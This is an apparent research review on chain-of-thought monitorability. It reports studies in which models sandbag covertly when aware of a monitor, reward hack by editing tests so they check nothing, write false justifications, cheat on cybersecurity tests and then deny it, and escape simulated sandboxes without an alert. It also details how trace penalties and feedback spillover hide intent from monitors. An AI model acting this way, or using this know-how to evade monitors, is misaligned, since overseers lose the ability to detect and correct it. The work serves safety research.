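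OpenAI introduced the score in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The company's account of that work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations of three kinds. The examples in the table come from *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), which reused six of the evaluations.

| Kind of evaluation | How researchers know what happened | Example | What the monitor looks for |
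|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the input and check whether the behaviour changes | A science question with a hint added | Signs that the hint influenced the answer |
| Process | Only a few known solution paths lead to the right answer | A physics problem that requires certain theorems | The theorems the model used |
| Outcome-property | They can check the property in the output itself | A question about a chart, with the chart removed | Signs that the model will pretend it could see the chart |

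Intervention tests are the hardest to score, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have chosen it anyway. Suppose a model picks an option 20 percent of the time without a hint and 80 percent of the time with a hint toward it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 hinted answers, or 75 percent, but nobody can tell which ones. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the monitor's detection rate by that minimum share and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags 60 percent of the hinted answers would score 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every response would score 1. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than a high g-mean².

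Researchers also have to exclude questions on which the hint has no effect. If they used the same responses to select questions and to score the monitor, they would favour questions on which the hint seemed to matter only by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how to avoid this by using one set of responses for selection and another for scoring. Van Deventer and colleagues score process tests only by how often the monitor finds a complete solution path in a correct response, so a process score can't be compared directly with a g-mean².

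### The trace, the actions and the answer

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that read only the actions and final output. Letting the monitor reason for longer also improved its results more when it could read the trace. This is the best evidence that exploratory reasoning helps overseers, because the comparison holds the model's behaviour constant and changes only what the monitor can read.

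In Young's experiments with misleading hints, more than half of the responses that followed a hint mentioned it only in the thinking. The share was 63 percent when the hint came from an answer key the models weren't supposed to have seen, but 39 percent when it was a professor's opinion. However, Young searched only these responses for keywords. The same search would also flag thinking that mentioned a hint and rejected it, so it could raise many false alarms if used as a monitor.

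OpenAI also found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, but trace length isn't the only factor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares a diffusion model with the ordinary Gemma model on the same evaluations. The diffusion model wrote shorter traces on all of them but was about as easy to monitor.

The effect of model size is less certain. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, gave them the same reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a large one that reasons briefly, and its trace is easier to monitor. Choosing the small model requires more computation and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the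 medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The idea is still useful because it gives developers a way to make oversight easier without inventing a better monitor.

Monitoring works much worse on some tests than on average. OpenAI's models were hard to monitor on Scruples, which tests whether a model changes its moral judgement to please the user. Van Deventer and colleagues tested 12 other models and found that most scored near the top of the scale for monitorability on physics, where a solution needs theorems, and near the bottom on Scruples, where a model can side with the user without writing down why.

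When the trace is uninformative, an overseer can ask the model follow-up questions. OpenAI tested this by keeping the original trace and answer in the model's context and asking, for example, whether it had used a hint it had been given. Monitors did better when they could read the reasoning the model wrote in response, especially when the original trace was short. Reading only its replies helped them less.

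Asking models whether they had cheated did not work well in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. It ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when asked, models identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote hardly any reasoning before they cheated. Others first discussed whether the step was cheating and then took it anyway, and a monitor could look for that discussion.

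### Reasoning in the thinking block and in the reply

If a provider withholds the reasoning trace, an outside researcher can still ask the model to reason in its visible reply. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used six open and proprietary reasoning models to test whether the two kinds of text are interchangeable.

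The texts differed in style, mainly in self-talk, checking, backtracking, signposting and planning how to respond to the user. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell thinking from visible reasoning with more than 90 percent accuracy. The differences were larger on harder questions and when reasoning changed the final answer, which is when an overseer would most want the original trace.

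The study also tested sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. When models knew about the monitor, they were much more likely to sandbag undetected in visible reasoning than in the thinking block, mainly because the visible reasoning left out explicit statements of intent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the covert success rate was 47 percent in visible reasoning and 8 percent in the thinking block. Visible reasoning was also harder to monitor in a test with hints. The Sonnet figures are the study's chosen example, so the gap may be smaller for other models.

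Models that know about a monitor can evade it more often, even when it reads both the trace and the answer. Li and colleagues (a different Li) tested sandbagging with such a monitor in 2025. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), the monitor approved 2 to 6 percent of successful attempts when the models didn't know about it and 16 to 36 percent when they did, so it still caught most of the covert attempts. For most models, trying to hide the sandbagging also made it less successful, perhaps because the trace and the answer come from the same computation and changing one affects the other.

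These results mean that when a provider withholds a model's thinking block, outside evaluators who monitor its visible reasoning instead may miss behaviour that the provider could detect. They also learn little about how well the provider's own monitor works, because it reads a different kind of text. Asking the model for visible reasoning may still help them find ordinary mistakes. Access to the thinking block is much better for detecting covert behaviour, but outside evaluators would need the provider's permission to get it.

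### Why seeing the trace may not be enough

Li, Ma and colleagues, who proposed the four visibility tiers, asked DeepSeek-14B and two larger open models whether pieces of code contained security vulnerabilities. A jury of three OpenAI models acted as the monitor. It read the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect.

The jury's labels matched the human labels on 42 percent of the held-out DeepSeek-14B responses, while always answering "correct" would have matched on 53 percent. Across the three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. For example, it unanimously accepted a DeepSeek-14B analysis in which null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The analysis was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the first null character.

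Part of the fault lay with the monitor. A second human expert, working from the same material as the jury, agreed moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's kappa with either expert was only about 0.15. When Li and colleagues gave the jury a stricter rubric, it went to the other extreme and labelled almost no analysis correct. They did not test the jury without the trace, so the experiment can't show whether the trace helped the jury, misled it or made no difference. The experiment also tested whether a monitor could judge the quality of technical work, which is a different task from spotting an admission of cheating.

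In the second experiment, models answered factual questions that sometimes included an expert's endorsement of a wrong option. A GPT-5.4 monitor that could see the trace correctly identified whether the endorsement had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But the monitor didn't need the trace, because the unaffected cases all had correct answers. A simple rule that checked whether the model had chosen the endorsed option would have worked just as well.

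The monitor's success also didn't establish that the traces were faithful. About 73 percent of them mentioned the endorsement, but a mention doesn't show how the endorsement affected the computation. Seven activation-patching tests failed to find a compact mechanism for its effect. Together, the two experiments support Li and colleagues' point that "visible", "faithful" and "monitorable" are separate claims about a trace.

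### Processed traces and latent reasoning

Many users of commercial models get a processed trace, yet researchers have hardly tested how well monitors work with one. OpenAI compared its models only with outside models that disclose their full reasoning. A direct test would give the same monitor the raw trace and then its summary for each response, and compare the scores. Only the provider could run this test on a model with hidden traces, but anyone could run it on an open model by adding a summariser.

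The loss could be large even with an accurate summariser. Suppose a monitor reading the raw trace flags 80 percent of cheating responses and clears 90 percent of honest ones. If the summary keeps the telltale passage in only 70 percent of the cases the monitor would have caught, the TPR falls to 56 percent. With the same TNR, g-mean² drops from 0.72 to 0.50. The loss might be smaller in practice, since a summary could also make relevant passages easier to find.

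LaTER left most of the reasoning in writing, but other latent methods leave none. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reasoned in writing, in latent steps or not at all. All were versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained to rely on hints to varying degrees. The hint was always the correct answer, and the monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

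The table shows approximate AUROC scores, averaged over several versions of each model. CODI is one of the two latent methods they tested.

| How the model reasons | What the monitor uses | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In writing | Trace and answer | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| In writing | Activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| In latent steps (CODI) | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| In latent steps (CODI) | Latent steps converted to text | 0.89 | 0.77 |
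| In latent steps (CODI) | Activations | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Not at all | Answer | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Not at all | Activations | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The written trace was useful in mathematics mainly because the answer often did not follow from it. When the model had relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last calculated step 79 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent otherwise. An answer that departs from the exploration looks like a failure of faithfulness, but it can therefore be a useful warning. The trace was much less useful on the common-sense questions, where the model could write a plausible case for whichever answer the hint suggested. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning that accompanied hint-reliant answers with unrelated reasoning, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

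Converting latent steps to text also worked better in mathematics, where the text often included numbers from the calculation. On the common-sense questions, one of the two conversion methods produced the same empty phrase about "People" every time. Processed traces may have the same problem, because a system can always supply text in place of the original reasoning, even if that text carries no information about it.

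Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of access matter more than whether the reasoning is written. That is fair for their small models, which had learned one specific bad habit, but less reassuring for large ones. Detecting the habit from activations required training a separate classifier on thousands of labelled cases, while a person reading a written trace can notice a problem nobody anticipated. The activation score for CODI also fell from 0.91 to 0.74 on a different set of common-sense questions.

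### How far models can control their traces

A monitor that relies on the trace has an advantage if models can't easily control what they write in it. Yueh-Han and colleagues measured this control in 2026 with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding a particular word. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

Press accounts give the same lowest control score for the 13 or so models in the original study, 0.1 percent, but different highest scores. The Decoder, in *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, reports a high of 36.1 percent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and says that most models stayed below 10 percent. Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives a maximum of about 15.4 percent. In either case, the models had much less control over their traces than over their final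 output, where The Decoder reports scores of 38 to 69 percent. This might explain why Claude Sonnet 4 hid its sandbagging much better in visible reasoning.

Some of the low scores result from how models habitually begin their reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B starts with "Okay" more than 99 percent of the time, even when the instruction calls for capital letters or another language. A trace that starts in the wrong format usually continues in it. Blocking the usual opening words raised average compliance from 8 to 25 percent, and adding an example of a compliant trace raised it to 49 percent. A model that fails to write in capitals because it starts with "Okay" may still be able to leave something out later in the trace.

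Omitting words from a trace also seems to be a separate ability from adding material or changing style. Across 12 models, those that were good at the latter two tended to be worse at omission. On the physics evaluation, ease of monitoring correlated positively with control over additions and style (0.29 to 0.74) and negatively with the ability to omit a specified word (−0.55). Twelve models are too few to rely on any one of these figures, and avoiding a word isn't the same as concealing a plan. But an overall controllability score combines abilities that may have opposite implications for oversight, so developers should report omission separately.

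Newer models score much higher. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, published by Financial Express, reports that in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that it was monitoring the trace, the model sometimes wrote much less reasoning, and some successful simulated attacks included no written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the trace would have had nothing to examine in those cases.

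The Russian business site Инк reports that in a study of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, models with greater control over their traces were no better at getting past monitors in some tests. Controllability is therefore best treated as an early warning, and researchers still need to test evasion directly.

### The trend by December 2026

Earlier tests of evasion were encouraging. In August, METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, found that models could not hide their reasoning from monitors, even weaker ones, without becoming much less accurate. GPT-4o-mini, by then an old, small model, still achieved an average AUROC of 0.82 as a monitor, and the stronger o3 reached 0.94.

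AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes a less favourable situation. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

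In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems beyond about 6 minutes this way. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large, and it means the serial-computation argument for monitoring traces applies to fewer tasks.

AISI also found that recent models were better at keeping specified content out of their traces, but they still had trouble doing so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions in this test, and AISI gives no figure for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

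AISI told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, reached 32 percent.

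The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused the task. About 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result therefore shows what the model can do under favourable conditions, but is a poor guide to how often a deployed model would escape undetected.

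This monitor's failures show that an overseer who loses the trace can't count on the actions to make up for it. They don't show that traces have become less useful, because the monitor never read the trace. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, monitors that read both the trace and the actions can, for now, still catch some attempts at sabotage and escape by GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. But OpenAI found that this model evaded trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, so the trace's contribution needs to be measured again for each new model.

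## Training experiments: what happens to reasoning when only the answer is graded

How much a monitor can learn from a reasoning trace depends partly on how the developer trained the model. One influential proposal is to grade the committed answer but not the exploratory reasoning. If nothing in the trace can lower the reward, training should not favour traces that leave out shortcuts or bad intentions. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere call monitorability fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

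Experiments support the claim that grading the reasoning trace can make it less candid, but they provide much less evidence that grading only the answer leaves the trace unchanged.

### Penalties on the trace

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI trained a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. Each task supplied a partly finished code repository and unit tests that the code had to pass. The model could reward hack, or earn the reward without solving the task, for example by making the software skip the tests. It found two hacks that worked in nearly all the training environments until OpenAI fixed the bugs that allowed them.

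GPT-4o, acting as the monitor, caught far more hacks when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. The monitored model often stated its plan outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often than an unpenalised one, but the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating. In one example, the unpenalised model wrote that it would skip all the tests and then did so, while the penalised model discussed several possible causes of a failing test in its reasoning, then edited the test so that it checked nothing.

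In the penalty experiment, the monitor read only the trace. The result shows that the penalty made the trace less informative, but not that the cheating became undetectable, because a monitor that also read the edits would probably have noticed an emptied test. OpenAI says that light pressure on the trace can make models more capable and better behaved, but it advises against strong pressure because developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

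Google reported a similar effect in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The card analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, the grader could see the model's thoughts, which put pressure on them, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the thoughts is therefore the likely cause of the rise, although the model still mentioned most hacks at the end.

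OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

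Safety researchers at Google DeepMind propose an explanation for why only some grades on the trace do harm. They expect harm when the model can't earn a high grade on the trace while describing the computation that earns a high reward for the answer. OpenAI's penalty created this conflict because the model was rewarded for hacking the tests and penalised for writing about it. A rule that the trace must be in capital letters creates no conflict, since the model can still describe a hack in capitals. The researchers tried conflicting and non-conflicting grades on two tasks, inserting backdoors in code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting grades but stayed high under the others. The conflicting grades were also harder to optimise, which may be why some earlier experiments found no concealment.

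### How a grade on the answer reaches the trace

The same conflict can arise when nobody grades the trace. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) penalised models for the content of their answers and found that the penalty also affected their reasoning. This effect, called feedback spillover, has two causes, and both can be seen in the rule that reinforcement learning uses to update a model.

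Let $T(y)$ be the reward for completing the task and $P(y)$ a negative score for an answer that contains something unwanted. With trace $z$ and question $x$, the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(T(y) + P(y)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) \;+\; \big(T(y) + P(y)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a text. The first term changes how likely the model is to write that trace, and the second how likely it is to write that answer after it. The penalty appears in both, even though it depends only on the answer.

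Penalizing what a model says in its answer can also change its reasoning, an effect Drori and colleagues call conditional feedback spillover. Suppose half of a model's reasoning traces mention a shortcut. The answer mentions the shortcut 80 percent of the time after those traces, but only 10 percent of the time after the others. If each mention in the answer is penalized one point, traces that mention the shortcut lose 0.8 points on average and the others lose 0.1. The overall average loss is 0.45, so traces that mention the shortcut score 0.35 below average and the others score 0.35 above it. Training therefore makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut in its reasoning.

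The other cause is generalisation. The same weights normally produce both the trace and the answer, so training the model to mention the shortcut less in its answers can make it mention the shortcut less anywhere. This effect, called parametric feedback spillover, would occur even if the penalty were missing from the first term.

Each remedy addresses only one cause. *Reward targeting* deletes $P(y)$ from the first term, so the trace earns credit only for completing the task and the penalty applies only to the answer's tokens. Used alone, it leaves the two stages sharing weights. *Mind & face*, an idea from Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model to write the trace and another to write the answer, so training on the answer's wording can't change the weights that produce the reasoning. However, the reasoning model still loses reward when a candid trace leads to a candid answer, unless reward targeting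 is used too.

### Three test settings

Drori and colleagues tested the remedies separately and together, averaging ten runs for each result.

| Task | Model | What the penalty targeted in the answer | Effect on the trace | Both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a solution to a Python script that contains the correct answer | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier", or talk of reading the script | Far fewer mentions of reading the answer, which the model still did | Spillover disappeared and reward stayed high |
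| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Qwen 14B | The derivative written out in full | The full derivative vanished | It mostly returned, with the same reward |
| Answer a question when a hint gives the answer | Qwen3-4B | Any mention of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions returned to about the unpenalised rate, but reward fell close to zero |

In the first and third tasks, the researchers chose the "correct" answer at random, so a model could score well only by reading the script or using the hint. If a model scored well and its trace mentioned neither, the trace left out how the model got its answers. This is a cleaner test than most hint experiments, in which the model might have reached the hinted answer by itself.

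The polynomial task is weaker evidence of concealment. The unwanted behaviour was writing a particular expression, so if the expression is missing from the trace, the model may have solved the problem another way. Drori and colleagues accept this objection and treat the task as a case where a penalty on the answer greatly changed how the model reasoned.

The remedies improved monitorability with little or no loss of reward in two of the three settings. But only the script and hint tasks involved concealment, so the remedies solved that problem with so little loss in only one of two cases. On the hint task, each remedy used alone also preserved the mentions and lowered the reward. A developer using mind & face would also have to train and run two models.

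The traces mostly lost text that the model didn't need to write. For example, the model can run a command that prints the script's contents without first announcing that it will. Spillover should do less damage to steps that the model needs to write out to solve the problem, but a remark that reveals an intention to cheat is often not one of those steps.

### Grading only correctness

Penalising what an answer mentions is different from checking whether it is right. Training on correctness and format doesn't directly favour a trace that leaves something out. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tests this kind of training on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B, both of which already wrote long traces. The researchers trained them for 800 steps on different mixtures of data and measured monitorability during training with g-mean², mostly on questions with hints. The table averages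 the two models' results over science, code and general questions.

| Training data | Gain in g-mean² in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat inflated. The first column gives the best score reached within 300 steps, so random variation between checkpoints would produce a gain even if training had no effect. The second column measures progress from that peak, which makes later gains look smaller. The differences between kinds of data are harder to explain this way. For example, science training lowered Qwen3-4B's monitorability on code and on sandbagging tests.

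Adding a stage of instruction-following data after the other training raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the DeepSeek model. Mixing all the data together from the start scored lower, at 0.633 and 0.500. However, the two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so the gains may be due to longer training rather than the order of the data.

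The paper attributes the gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the trace. This makes the gains less encouraging, because the hints are in the prompt, and a model that attends to it more may mention hints more often without its trace becoming a better record of anything else. More capable checkpoints were not reliably easier to monitor. Allowing longer responses during training seemed to reduce the gains, and very hard training problems produced almost none, which is a poor sign for frontier models that train on hard problems with long traces.

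Rewarding correct answers keeps a model's reasoning candid only if the grader judges correctness accurately. Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed hints, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints. The reward was for the choice of answer, so a developer can end up with misleading reasoning traces without penalising models for mentioning hints.

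### From pretraining to deployment

Grading is only one influence on a reasoning trace. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote. It assesses monitorability indirectly, through how well a model performs without written reasoning and how much control it has over its trace (controllability).

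The results for pretraining concern perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 4 for a model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter. Developers work to lower it because lower perplexity tends to go with greater general ability. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning could also do more without writing out their reasoning. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

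Some architectural changes had a similar effect. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can carry out more sequential steps before writing anything. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is built this way. No policy on grading traces can prevent this kind of loss, because the model needs the written steps less from the start.

The findings on controllability are harder to reconcile. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. According to The Decoder, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cut controllability more than tenfold. By November, Wang and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase it, and GPT-6 Astra had scored far higher than its predecessors.

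The content of the training may matter more than the amount. METR (2026) fine-tuned models on one set of instructions about how to reason and tested them on another. Controllability rose by 5.9 percent on average, or 5.0 percent after METR removed an instruction type that was nearly the same in both sets. So training that isn't aimed at any monitor can make a model better at shaping its trace, at least in single exchanges. METR says the effect on agents that work over many turns is unclear.

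Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. They rightly call both of their measures imperfect, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can control its trace may not use that control to hide anything.

### Training traces to be informative

If training can make traces less useful to a monitor, it might also repair them. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a trace for how much it tells a reader about the model's own output. In information theory this quantity is

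$$I(z; y \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, z)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. It is high when the answer is hard to predict from the question but easy to predict once someone has read the trace. The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor looks for.

The method improved monitorability in all three models tested whose traces had become less monitorable, one through compression of the trace, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. In models with undamaged traces, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

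This objective grades the trace instead of leaving it ungraded, and it rewards traces that make the answer easy to predict, which isn't quite the same as rewarding candour. A false justification for a hinted answer could earn a high reward because it makes the answer easy to predict, even though it hides the hint. The objective therefore seems better suited to showing what a model is about to do than why it does it. It may also discourage the answer stage from departing from a wrong draft.

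### From small models to large ones

The experiments on feedback spillover used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and each penalty targeted one narrow kind of content closely tied to the task. Developers of large models usually grade answers on many qualities at once, such as helpfulness, tone and safety, so the pressure to leave out any one kind of content may be weaker. In two of the tasks, the model also had to cheat to score well, while most real tasks have an honest solution.

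Other differences could make spillover worse at scale. In an earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B, Drori's team used a language model judge to penalise answers that talked about reading the script. After 10,000 training episodes, the penalised models passed 11 percentage points less often than unpenalised ones, which suggests that concealment hurt performance. In many answers, the model claimed it couldn't read the script while reading it in the same turn. But a single run of 40,000 episodes passed 87 percent of the time, above the 82.6 percent average of the shorter runs, with almost no mention of the script in the trace. One run is weak evidence, but frontier models train for far longer than any of these.

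Whenever the penalised content became rarer in the answers and task reward rose, it also became rarer in the trace, so the researchers did not have to search for penalties that produced this effect. Because the mechanism follows from the ordinary update rule, there is no obvious model size at which the effect should stop, although a larger model might learn to treat reasoning and answering more separately.

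Large models do seem to keep some of that separation. Claude Sonnet 4 hid sandbagging far less often in its thinking block than in its visible reasoning, which would be surprising if training on answers had made the model equally guarded in both. But the comparison can't show how open the model would have been in its thinking block without spillover. The Google run and OpenAI's accidental grading can't show this either, because the grader saw the trace in both cases. Drori and colleagues recommend that developers test this directly by training copies of a frontier model with and without a penalty on the answer and comparing their traces. They also ask developers who cite trace monitoring as a safeguard to explain what they did about spillover.

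## What deployed systems show, and what developers and readers report

Outsiders can't test the leading commercial models for feedback spillover because their developers don't release the raw reasoning traces. The public learns about those traces mainly from product documentation, the system cards that companies publish with new models, and evaluators with special access.

### Who can see the trace

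Developers who build products on a company's model could once get some raw traces. According to Anthropic's older guide, *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. In the rare cases where customers needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models, they had to contact the sales team. Anthropic states that no setting returns full reasoning today. Google also replaced raw traces with summaries, and developers objected, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*.

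| Observer | OpenAI's GPT-6 models | Anthropic's current Claude models | Google's Gemini 3 models | gpt-oss (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Answer, and a summary in ChatGPT | Answer, and a summary if the app shows one | Answer, and a summary if the app shows one | Answer, and whatever else the operator shows |
| App developer | Answer, and a summary on request | Answer, and a summary on request | Answer, and a summary on request | Raw trace and answer |
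| Company monitor | Raw trace, actions and answer | Has access to the raw trace | Has access to the raw trace | The operator can monitor everything |
| Outside evaluator | Raw traces of some models, by agreement | Same as an app developer, unless Anthropic grants more | Same as an app developer, unless Google grants more | Raw trace and answer |

The entries for app developers come from the current guides of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's own monitoring and the access it gave evaluators. Anthropic's servers decrypt the full reasoning when a conversation continues, and Google bases its summaries on the full reasoning. Both companies can therefore read the traces, but this doesn't show how closely they monitor them.

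All three companies provide the summary only if an app developer requests it, and OpenAI may first require proof of the customer's identity. Anthropic's newer models omit the summary by default, so the answer starts appearing sooner, but the customer pays the same.

In an example from OpenAI's guide, someone asks for the capital of France. The summary mentions the history, art and culture of Paris and the option of adding a hint of its charm, but the answer is simply "The capital of France is Paris." Outsiders can't check whether the model considered that option or the summariser embellished a much shorter trace.

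AISI found that up to 80 percent of summaries were missing when GPT-6 Astra worked through long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's system card includes this finding and AISI's warning that such gaps could undermine planned monitoring that relies on the summaries.

App developers have reported similar problems on OpenAI's forum. JD42's thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes a summary setting that stopped returning anything. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer using GPT-5 reports getting at least half of the summaries, with many still blank. *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* collects cases in which coding tools received empty or garbled summaries from OpenAI's servers. People usually post on such forums when something has gone wrong, so these threads can't show how often summaries fail.

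Getting a model to reason in its visible reply has also become harder. Several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the response, and Anthropic has a separate refusal category for this, "reasoning_extraction". Outside researchers who can't see the thinking block may therefore lose some of the visible reasoning they use as a substitute, although it was already much worse than the thinking block for detecting sandbagging.

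### The reasons for hiding traces

One reason to hide a model's reasoning is to stop competitors from copying the model through distillation, which means training another model on its output. DeepSeek showed that distillation works by training Qwen models on R1's output. OpenAI lets customers pass encrypted reasoning from one request to the next, but to guard against distillation, it deletes that reasoning if they switch to another family of models partway through a conversation. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also deletes the reasoning if they edit earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic says that its summaries prevent "misuse", which could include copying.

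Hiding the trace doesn't fully protect it. Ronacher mentions a 2026 paper on extracting traces from closed models. He also reports that the defences can block harmless requests, as when GPT-5.6 Terra's safety filters stopped it from checking the spelling of a blog post about how reasoning works. The risk of copying is a weak reason to withhold traces from evaluators, because they can sign confidentiality agreements.

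A second reason to hide the trace is to keep it candid. OpenAI argued for o1 that an untrained trace is more useful to a monitor but may not be fit for users to see. Hiding the trace removes one incentive to train it, because users can't complain about text they can't read. But a company can also publish a trace that it hasn't graded in training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and hiding the trace doesn't prevent feedback spillover.

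The same untrained traces may contain harmful or private material, so OpenAI tells operators of gpt-oss not to show them to users. Suppose a shop instructs its customer-service model to offer refunds of up to 50 euros, but to start at 20. The model's answer offers 20 euros, but its trace quotes the whole instruction. Having a second model summarise the trace, as OpenAI recommends, would protect the shop, but that model can also make mistakes.

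This is a reason to filter what users see, but not what a monitor sees if its job is to find such material. OpenAI's advice also includes no estimate of how often an acceptable answer follows a trace with harmful or private content. To measure this, researchers would have to judge traces and answers separately, because a count of all such traces would include cases in which the answer is harmful as well.

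Companies also say that raw traces are hard to read. VentureBeat reports that when developers complained about Google's change, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called it "purely cosmetic". He said that it made the Gemini app cleaner and that very few of the app's users read the thoughts. Ronacher regrets that companies hide traces but agrees that those of open models can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep them separate from the answer.

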